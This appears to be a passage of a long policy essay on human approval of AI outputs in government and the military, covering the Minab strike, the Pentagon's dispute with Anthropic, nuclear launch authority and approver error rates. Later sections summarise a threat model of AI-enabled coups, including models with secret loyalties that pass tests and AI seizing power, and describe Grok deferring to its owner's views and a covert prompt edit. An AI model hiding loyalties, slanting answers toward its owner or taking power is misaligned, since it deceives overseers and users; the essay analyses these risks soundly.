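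Manson reports that Maven's first models correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

AI can also affect an approval by detecting something that people have missed. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had not noticed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died.

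The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but did not establish who was inside. Maven gave the commander a new target at Barisha, whereas at Minab it reportedly passed on an old human mistake.

### Who has answered for the strike

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation into Minab, so the command that carried out the strike also controlled the inquiry. The investigation was in its final stages in June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News goes further, saying CNN reported that nobody had ever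 ordered that review.

The investigation's report was still unpublished when officials spoke to Bloomberg in September. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No news of its release had appeared by mid-November.

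A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline, because it decides when the report is complete. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said in October that the investigation was continuing. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

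The October article in The Straits Times does not name anyone whom the investigators held responsible. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican member of Congress, had blamed Hegseth in a resolution to impeach him, which is a political accusation and not a finding of the inquiry. DeCamp reports that the resolution links the strike to Hegseth's dismantling of civilian protection and his removal of senior military lawyers.

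A United Nations fact-finding mission blamed the US as a state. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Kayhan adds that the mission believed American forces knew of a significant risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly, which is a more serious charge than using an outdated record by mistake.

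The mission's report is not legally binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it and claimed that Iran was the only side to have committed war crimes.

Everyone in the chain could blame someone else. The commander could say that specialists had reviewed the target, and the specialists could blame the database. Palantir has said that it was not responsible for the data. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 could show that they had recorded them. None of these replies would show whether the person giving it had enough time and information to do more.

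If the Pentagon eventually blames only an analyst who failed to update the database, that person could become a moral crumple zone. Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams and the administration decided how quickly the attack had to begin, so they had more control than the analyst over the conditions in which officers approved the strike.

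## The Pentagon, Anthropic and whether a supplier may approve uses

Less than three months before the strike on Minab, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over a hypothetical missile attack. Michael was renegotiating the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which reportedly worked inside Maven. In early December 2025 he asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States because of its rule against autonomous weapons.

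Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during a missile attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

Michael himself has given two accounts. According to an Associated Press story published by WTOP, he said on a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to an exception when he raised the missile scenario, and to another when he then raised a drone swarm. Later that month he said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic first suggested a call and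 later offered to write exceptions into the contract. An operator could fire at once under a written exception, but having to call during the attack would make Anthropic an approver.

The declaration appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Her ruling cites no minutes of the December meeting, so it is still unclear what Amodei said.

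### Three kinds of supplier power

Anthropic openly sought fixed contractual limits, which rule out certain uses in advance. By January 2026 its policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the military used Claude. Anthropic might therefore never learn that an officer had broken them.

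Requiring the supplier's permission case by case would be a form of output approval. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Amodei had said four days earlier that the company had never tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

Michael's memo also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during active operations, apparently a reference to the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Albergotti reports that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid and that a Palantir executive alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denies expressing concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A commander might understandably worry that such questions would lead to Anthropic demanding to approve future operations, though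 asking about a past raid is not itself such a demand.

Real-time permission would also be a poor safeguard. In Michael's scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond. An Anthropic employee who answered the call would probably have neither the radar data nor the time to study it, so their approval would be nominal.

The supplier can also influence what the model refuses to do. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and in 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has monitoring software that scores requests for risk but cannot block them, although the model could still refuse them.

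A refusal like this could stop an operator at a critical moment. Calling Anthropic would not help because, according to Lin, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The Pentagon tests each model before deployment, but tests can miss rare refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, a test of 1,000 independent requests has a 63 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and a test of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance.

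| Kind of power | Did Anthropic seek it? | What the Pentagon said | Effect in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contractual limits | Yes, on two uses | Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" | The contract may forbid a use, but Anthropic cannot block it |
| Case-by-case permission | It denies this | Anthropic wanted an "approval role" | An operator who waits for an answer may lose the time to act |
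| Refusals built into the model | Not as a contract term, but it trains Claude | Anthropic could secretly alter a future version | The model may refuse, and Anthropic cannot change it remotely |

### What "all lawful uses" leaves to the government

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the government's lawyers normally decide first what it allows. The department can also change some of the rules itself, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

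Emails between Amodei and Michael, which became public in court at the end of June, show that their disagreement had narrowed. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that they were arguing over limits on Claude's use rather than access to it. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and were "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

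The Pentagon would not sign a contract that excluded the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, although it said it wanted neither. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

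One explanation is that the two sides meant different things by the same words. Michael complained on the podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". Amodei argued in the emails that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency collects public posts, photographs and property records on ten million Americans. Its staff could never read them all, but AI could use them to compile a profile of each person. The Pentagon might consider this lawful collection, and Anthropic might consider it mass surveillance.

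The term "human involvement" is just as unclear. An officer who launches a drone that later chooses its own target is involved in the attack but has not approved the target.

The Pentagon also objected to negotiating exceptions at all. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," and Michael said he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

### The ultimatum and the designation

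On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

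Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal basis for this wider ban.

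The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, under two laws. The department's regulations for using one of them required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganisation, but Lin found that the department had broken its own rule. Requiring a particular official's judgement is of little use if the department can substitute someone with a stake in the result.

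On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In a memo two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction in California that blocked one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers.

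On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They found the balance favoured the government but agreed that the case needed a quick decision.

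The final rulings went in opposite directions.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the risk must involve malice | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
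| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The designation stays in force |

The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reading of the older law rather than rejecting it. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which the wording cannot explain. Lin relied on Hegseth's post and Michael's memo, which repeatedly referred to Anthropic's public statements. The appeals court found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

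The Washington majority was most concerned about refusals built into the model. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after deployment, but the majority held that Anthropic's training of the model was enough to create a risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court cited Claude's refusals at one agency and accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

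The fear of refusals is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because every supplier trains its model and any model may refuse unexpectedly. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, on the majority's reasoning, a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

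Lin ruled on whether the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully, and accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The Washington court ruled that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Neither court decided who ought to control military AI. An official can act within his authority and still make a poor decision, so the Washington ruling does not show that Anthropic's limits were dangerous or that "all lawful uses" is a wise rule.

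On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No news of a decision had appeared by early December. In California, Lin's permanent injunction remained in place, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action there.

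The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven. On television on 20 November, Michael said only that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His statement leaves room for other uses. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software.

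### The case for government control

If a company can rule out a lawful military use, unelected people have some power over how the country defends itself. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. People who support Anthropic's two limits might object if another company banned the use of its model to defend an ally.

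Contract restrictions could also slow urgent decisions. Michael described a laser automatically shooting down incoming drones while soldiers sleep on a base. A commander there shouldn't have to work out whether the laser counts as a defensive system or an autonomous weapon under a contract written years earlier. Even if the supplier cannot switch off the model, a careful officer could hesitate for fear of breaking the contract.

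Thayer (2026) makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that it creates uncertainty during operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

These arguments are very strong against case-by-case permission but weaker against a fixed limit with a clear exception for missile defence, because an operator can know that rule before an attack begins. An "all lawful uses" clause also does not guarantee democratic control. Congress is part of the elected government too, and the clause lets the executive go ahead with a new use of AI that Congress has not yet considered, without asking it.

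### The case for a supplier's limits

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A supplier is well placed to judge this because it knows how its model was trained and where it fails. The Pentagon would not expect an aircraft manufacturer to approve flights beyond an aircraft's tested range. However, the Pentagon also tests Claude itself, and if a later version proved reliable enough, this reason would no longer apply.

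On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Laws often take years to change, and in the meantime an agency could compile profiles of millions of people. A supplier's refusal could delay this while Congress decides what to allow. But Anthropic's knowledge of Claude gives it no special authority over how much privacy Americans should have. Its best claim here is more modest, that a company may decline to take part in something it considers wrong.

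The two limits would also not restrict most military uses of Claude. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike, but that such a use would not have broken its rules. The limits concern weapons that choose targets without a person, and people approved the target at Minab. A supplier's limits therefore cannot replace better checks inside the military.

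### Keeping the power to replace a supplier

A middle position would let a supplier set fixed limits on how its product is used, provided that the government can always buy another product for the uses the supplier refuses.

Both sides have accepted parts of this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin and Thayer agree that the parties may stop working together. The Pentagon could have ended its own contracts with Anthropic without declaring the company a risk. Its lawyers argued that this would not have dealt with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That concern is fair, because a supplier's limits can still apply when its model is part of another company's product. But the Pentagon could also require its main contractors to disclose those limits and offer an alternative.

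Replacing Claude was harder than Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggested. In February it was one of the few models available for classified work, according to Albergotti. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by early March, but some of them still had to prepare their systems for classified use. The Pentagon took about seven months to announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and used Claude in the war with Iran during that time.

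A power that takes seven months to use is too slow for a 90-second emergency. The Pentagon would need a second model already tested and running on its classified networks, a contract that let it keep using the first model during the switch, and terms for missile defence settled in advance. Running two models costs more, and the second may be less capable, but the Pentagon would depend less on any one company.

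A new supplier would also influence the model through training. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with Elon Musk's Grok, a different company would shape what the model refuses to do.

The power to replace a supplier should also be separate from the power to punish it. A company that could lose all its defence business, rather than only the contract in dispute, may accept terms it considers unsafe. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

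If the state can always find another supplier, however, one company's refusal will not prevent a use for long. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected. The legal publication Lawfare, cited by Albergotti, argued that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving them to talks between a defence secretary and a chief executive. For example, a law against using AI to compile profiles of Americans from bulk data would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

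## Whether a single approver gains too much power

The Pentagon refused to give a supplier any say over its operations, which kept those decisions with officials. The gravest decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, belongs to the president of the United States alone, although the crews who launch them must work in pairs or larger teams. The president is not approving an AI system's output, but the launch rules show what a single approver protects against and what a second one adds.

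### Two officers to launch and one president to order

According to the United States Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule for crews is meant to stop anyone who is alone with a nuclear weapon from mishandling it, by mistake or on purpose. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains how this works for land-based missiles. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. After the president chooses a strike and proves their identity with a code, a command centre sends the crews an encrypted order. The officers compare codes in the order with a card from a locked safe, and use further codes to unlock the missiles. Both officers in a crew then turn their keys together, which counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles.

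Neither a single officer nor a whole crew can launch a missile alone. Even two crews who conspired would lack the unlocking codes, which arrive with the launch order.

The voting rule also makes it hard for crews to block an order. The missiles would still launch if six officers in three crews refused. Four refusals would block the launch only if they came from four different crews. Suppose each crew has a one in ten chance of failing to vote, for any reason. If a launch needed all five votes, 41 per cent of orders would fail. Because a launch needs only two, the chance of failure is 0.1^5 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4, or about one in 2,200.

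The US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a limit on the armed forces. In July 1945 the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order for the first atomic bombings, under which the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Knight-Boyle argues that President Truman probably took personal authority over nuclear weapons that August because he had been left out of much of the planning. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948.

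According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, past reforms and sole authority itself were meant to prevent an unauthorised launch by a rogue commander or by mistake. Today's reformers worry about an unwise but authorised launch, which a second key in a missile silo does little to prevent.

### Whether anyone can refuse the president

The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members of the armed forces must disobey an illegal order, but few could recognise one. A missile crew underground does not know why the president wants a strike or whether an attack is under way. Crews must presume that the order is legal, and the penalty for disobeying a legal order in wartime can be death. They can verify that an order is genuine,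 but their approval is only nominally a check on the president's judgement.

Senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, are best placed to object. General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that he would ask the president what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. The Congressional Research Service expects such doubts to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

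In a war, officers may have little time to ask questions about an order. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president ordering a strike out of nowhere. He saw less protection against "the president being erratic in a war", when the law gives a commander-in-chief more freedom to act.

Officials have twice tried to add a second approver informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the most senior military officer, asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither man had a legal right to stop the president, and Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officials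 could use an informal veto like this to stop a reckless president, but generals could also use it to overrule a sensible one.

### Speed, civilian control and the case for a second approver

Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from nearby submarines in about half that time. Detection, communication and launch take up part of that time, so analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but ground radars might need about ten minutes to confirm it independently. A president could therefore order a strike before that confirmation arrives. American systems produced several false warnings during the Cold War, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

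Supporters of sole authority reply that this speed deters attack. An enemy who expected two American officials to argue for 20 minutes might hope to destroy American missiles before they were launched. However, American submarines would probably survive such an attack, so the president could wait. Speed is also unnecessary for an unprovoked American first strike, because no enemy missiles are on their way.

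The civilian-control argument against a second approver is that voters elected the president but not the defence secretary, who is usually proposed for the role. Knight-Boyle thinks that giving the secretary a veto would probably be unconstitutional, and that a secretary appointed by the president would be unlikely to use it. These two objections conflict, because a secretary who never refuses doesn't override the voters' choice, while a second approver is useful only if they will sometimes overrule the president.

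Knight-Boyle reviews several reforms, and each leaves a problem unsolved.

| Proposal | What would change | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senator Markey and Representative Lieu | Congress would have to approve a nuclear first strike | It does not allow for a war already under way |
| Bill by Representative Peters | The defence secretary would certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal | Officials could disagree about what counts as a first strike when an attack is imminent |
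| Proposal by the scholars Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary would certify that an order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except during an enemy attack | The president appoints both officials |
| Proposal by the former defence secretary William Perry and Tom Collina | The president would keep sole authority, but land-based missiles would come off alert | Rival powers might race to put missiles back on alert in a crisis |

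She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing the weapons would remove its risks. Her objections to a second approver are convincing for retaliation, because the country might be unable to respond to approaching missiles if that person were dead or unreachable. They are weaker for a first strike in peacetime, when the second approver's absence would only prevent the United States from starting a nuclear war that day. Requiring two approvers could still weaken deterrence somewhat, because the United States deliberately leaves open whether it would use nuclear weapons first.

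In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it does not specify how many people must decide or what AI-generated information they may use. A president could comply with it while ordering a strike alone because an AI system wrongly detected incoming missiles.

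### If AI replaces the people who could refuse

Even a sole approver usually needs help. Knight-Boyle quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver, who told senators in 2017 that a president "would require lots of people cooperating with him" to carry out an unprovoked strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this need and allow a small group to seize a country. Their argument has four steps:

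1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out the plan.
2. These people can refuse, resist or warn others, so a leader with few supporters will probably fail.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work.
4. If the AI obeys the leader, nobody remains whose refusal would stop the plan.

AI could make a coup much easier without replacing everyone involved. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI does the work of 950 of them, the chance that none of the other 50 exposes it rises to about 60 per cent. Real conspirators influence one another, and one leak does not always stop a coup, but the example shows why the number of people matters.

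The second step does not always hold, even without AI, because people who refuse can stop a plan only if their leader cannot carry it out without them. The missile squadrons can launch despite six refusals because their designers wanted a legal order to be carried out.

AI may replace some kinds of work much sooner than others. Software can already draft orders and sort surveillance data, but holding a parliament building against a crowd would take reliable machines or people with guns. A country whose army is still mostly human soldiers therefore keeps much of its protection against one person gaining too much power. That protection would shrink if armed forces moved towards AI that acts first while a person only monitors it, as the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine suggests they may.

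The fourth step assumes that the AI will obey, but a developer could train a model to refuse to help with a coup. Governments may not welcome such a model; the Pentagon, for example, feared that Claude would refuse a request during an operation. Yet a government that wants AI never to refuse a lawful order should still want it to refuse an unlawful one, though lawyers often disagree about whether an order is lawful. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, in which an AI passes its tests but serves the person who had it built.

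A leader might also lose control of the AI. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper argued that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use humans to control it. An AI with its own goals could then take power. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but it makes a reckless leader's attempt more dangerous.

Relying on fewer people could also prevent some coups, because disloyal generals would have fewer soldiers to recruit. Rival politicians, courts and companies may have AI too. AI's effect on the risk of a coup therefore depends on who controls it and whether one person controls most of it. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) discusses the threat at length.

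A version of the argument also applies to a benefits office, although an official who signs benefit decisions cannot overthrow a government. Suppose the agency head illegally orders staff to refuse every claim from one town. If 200 caseworkers handle the claims, some would probably object or call a journalist. If AI drafts the refusals and one official signs them, the agency head needs to persuade only that official.

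### Letting through, blocking and hiding

A sole approver can let an output through, block it, or keep other people from seeing it. Letting an output through is the most visible of these powers, because a claimant who loses a benefit receives a letter and can challenge the decision, and a wrongful strike leaves wreckage and witnesses.

Blocking an output is harder to notice. A claimant whose award is awaiting approval knows that no money has arrived, but may not know that the system recommended payment weeks ago. The approver can use this power for personal advantage without making a false statement, by signing some people's awards quickly and leaving others until next month.

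An approver can hide an output only if they see it before anyone else does. Suppose a defence department uses AI to summarise test reports, and each summary goes first to the official who approves it. One summary concludes that a weapon the official favours keeps failing. If the official withholds the summary, nobody else knows it exists, so nobody can appeal. Under New Zealand's guidance, by contrast, the analyst who produced an AI summary has already seen it when the Deputy Secretary decides whether staff may use it.

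In the American nuclear launch system, the president alone decides whether to launch, but other people also see the warning of an attack. Ground stations send satellite data at once to three command centres in different parts of the country. A president can ignore a warning or overreact to it, but cannot easily hide it from the officers who monitor the data. Any agency could copy this by sending every AI output to a second reader who has no power to approve it.

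### Grok and its owner's views

The person who signs may also have less power than the people who decide what that person sees. Even the president usually chooses from a book of prepared strikes, which a former military aide compared to a breakfast menu. The president can ask for a new option, but planners could not prepare a large one in time during an attack. The planners follow written guidance from the president, and lawyers review the options, but a commercial AI model may be shaped by influences that no official has approved.

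For example, in July 2025 Grok 4, the new version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering, according to The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it*. When a user asked about the conflict in the Middle East without mentioning Musk, the chatbot looked up his views. A video by the independent researcher Simon Willison shows the chatbot explaining that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

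This does not prove that Musk asked for the behaviour, since a model might learn to treat its owner as an authority without being told to. But a user who relied on the answer would be influenced by Musk either way. Willison could at least see the search, whereas a model trained to express Musk's opinions could have given the same answer without searching.

A single employee, not just the owner, can change a model's answers to many people without the company's approval. In May 2025 Grok repeatedly raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

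On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added a government version of Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The Pentagon said staff could use Grok for tasks such as supply management and market research for purchases.

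Using Grok for market research creates a possible conflict of interest, because Musk's rocket company also sells to the Pentagon. Suppose a purchasing officer asks Grok to compare three satellite launch companies, and its summary mentions every delay at two of them but omits those at Musk's. The officer could check each sentence, find it accurate and still sign an unfair contract. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

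*Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a court in Mississippi that Grok had helped to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He made the statement in defence of xAI, which faced a lawsuit over pollution from a data centre, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. "Helped" could mean anything from recommending targets to summarising documents.

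It is unclear how much of the public version's training and instructions the government version of Grok shares, whether it has ever looked up Musk's views, and whether Musk or his staff can change its answers after delivery. In late 2025 a group of Jewish members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that it would be a serious risk if Musk "retains the ability to directly alter outputs". They did not claim to know that he had this ability. Vincent reports that Grok has clearance for sensitive unclassified data, but this clearance covers how safely the system handles data, not whether its answers are impartial.

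The Pentagon could test for favouritism without access to the model's training. Testers could submit the same bids twice, swapping the companies' names the second time, and see whether the ranking follows the bid or the name. Staff could also ask Gemini and ChatGPT, which are on the same platform, the same important question. All three models might repeat a common error from the internet, but they are unlikely to share a bias towards one owner. Neither test would reveal a bias that appears only in rare circumstances.

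### The arithmetic of two approvers

Suppose an approver approves 20 per cent of bad outputs and blocks 5 per cent of good ones. If a second person with the same error rates must also approve, and their errors are independent, together they approve 4 per cent of bad outputs (0.2 × 0.2) but block 9.75 per cent of good ones (1 − 0.95²), because either person can block an output. If both err on the same outputs, the rates stay at 20 and 5 per cent.

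Most pairs of approvers make partly correlated errors. If p is the share of bad outputs that each approves, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share that both approve is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 20 per cent and r at 0.5, both approve 12 per cent of bad outputs. The correlation may be close to 1 when two people rely on the same outdated record, as reviewers apparently did before the strike on Minab.

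The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. Three of its rules depend on independent errors.

| Approval rule | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs blocked | Bad approved, out of 50 | Good blocked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 5% | 10 | 48 |
| Both of two, identical errors | 20% | 5% | 10 | 48 |
| Both of two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% | 6 | 70 |
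| Both of two, independent | 4% | 9.75% | 2 | 93 |
| Either of two, independent | 36% | 0.25% | 18 | 2 |
| Two of three, independent | 10.4% | 0.7% | 5 | 7 |

Requiring two independent approvers stops eight more bad outputs than requiring one, but blocks about 45 more good ones. The second approver is worthwhile if a bad output does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a blocked good one. An air strike easily meets that test, but a small housing award may not, because a family waiting for the money could suffer more than the agency would from paying someone by mistake.

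Requiring approval from two out of three people reduces both kinds of error compared with a single approver. It also prevents any one person from approving or blocking an output alone. The third person needs to review only the outputs on which the first two disagree, about 106 of the 1,000 in this example. The agency must still pay two people to read everything.

With two approvers, each may also take less care because the other will check. If each then wrongly approves 45 per cent of bad outputs instead of 20 per cent, about 20 per cent will still get past both, even if their errors are independent. The agency would then have doubled the number of approvers without stopping any more bad outputs. The EU's AI Act requires two people to check some biometric matches separately. This reduces copying but cannot guarantee that either person checks carefully.

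### Safeguards that limit one approver's power

A log protects against a dishonest approver only if the approver cannot control what goes into it. The software should record each output before the approver sees it, so that the log includes any output the approver withholds. It should also list withheld outputs separately. If an approver hides 10 of 1,000 outputs, an auditor who reads a random 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of finding even one. With the separate list, the auditor can read all ten in an afternoon.

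It also matters who reads the log. Polish counsellors knew that the ministry could see every profile they changed, and feared trouble if anyone questioned a change. An auditor or court outside the agency could ask about suspicious approvals as well as refusals. For secret military work, an inspector or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could do this. But a log helps mainly after the event, when it may be too late to undo the harm.

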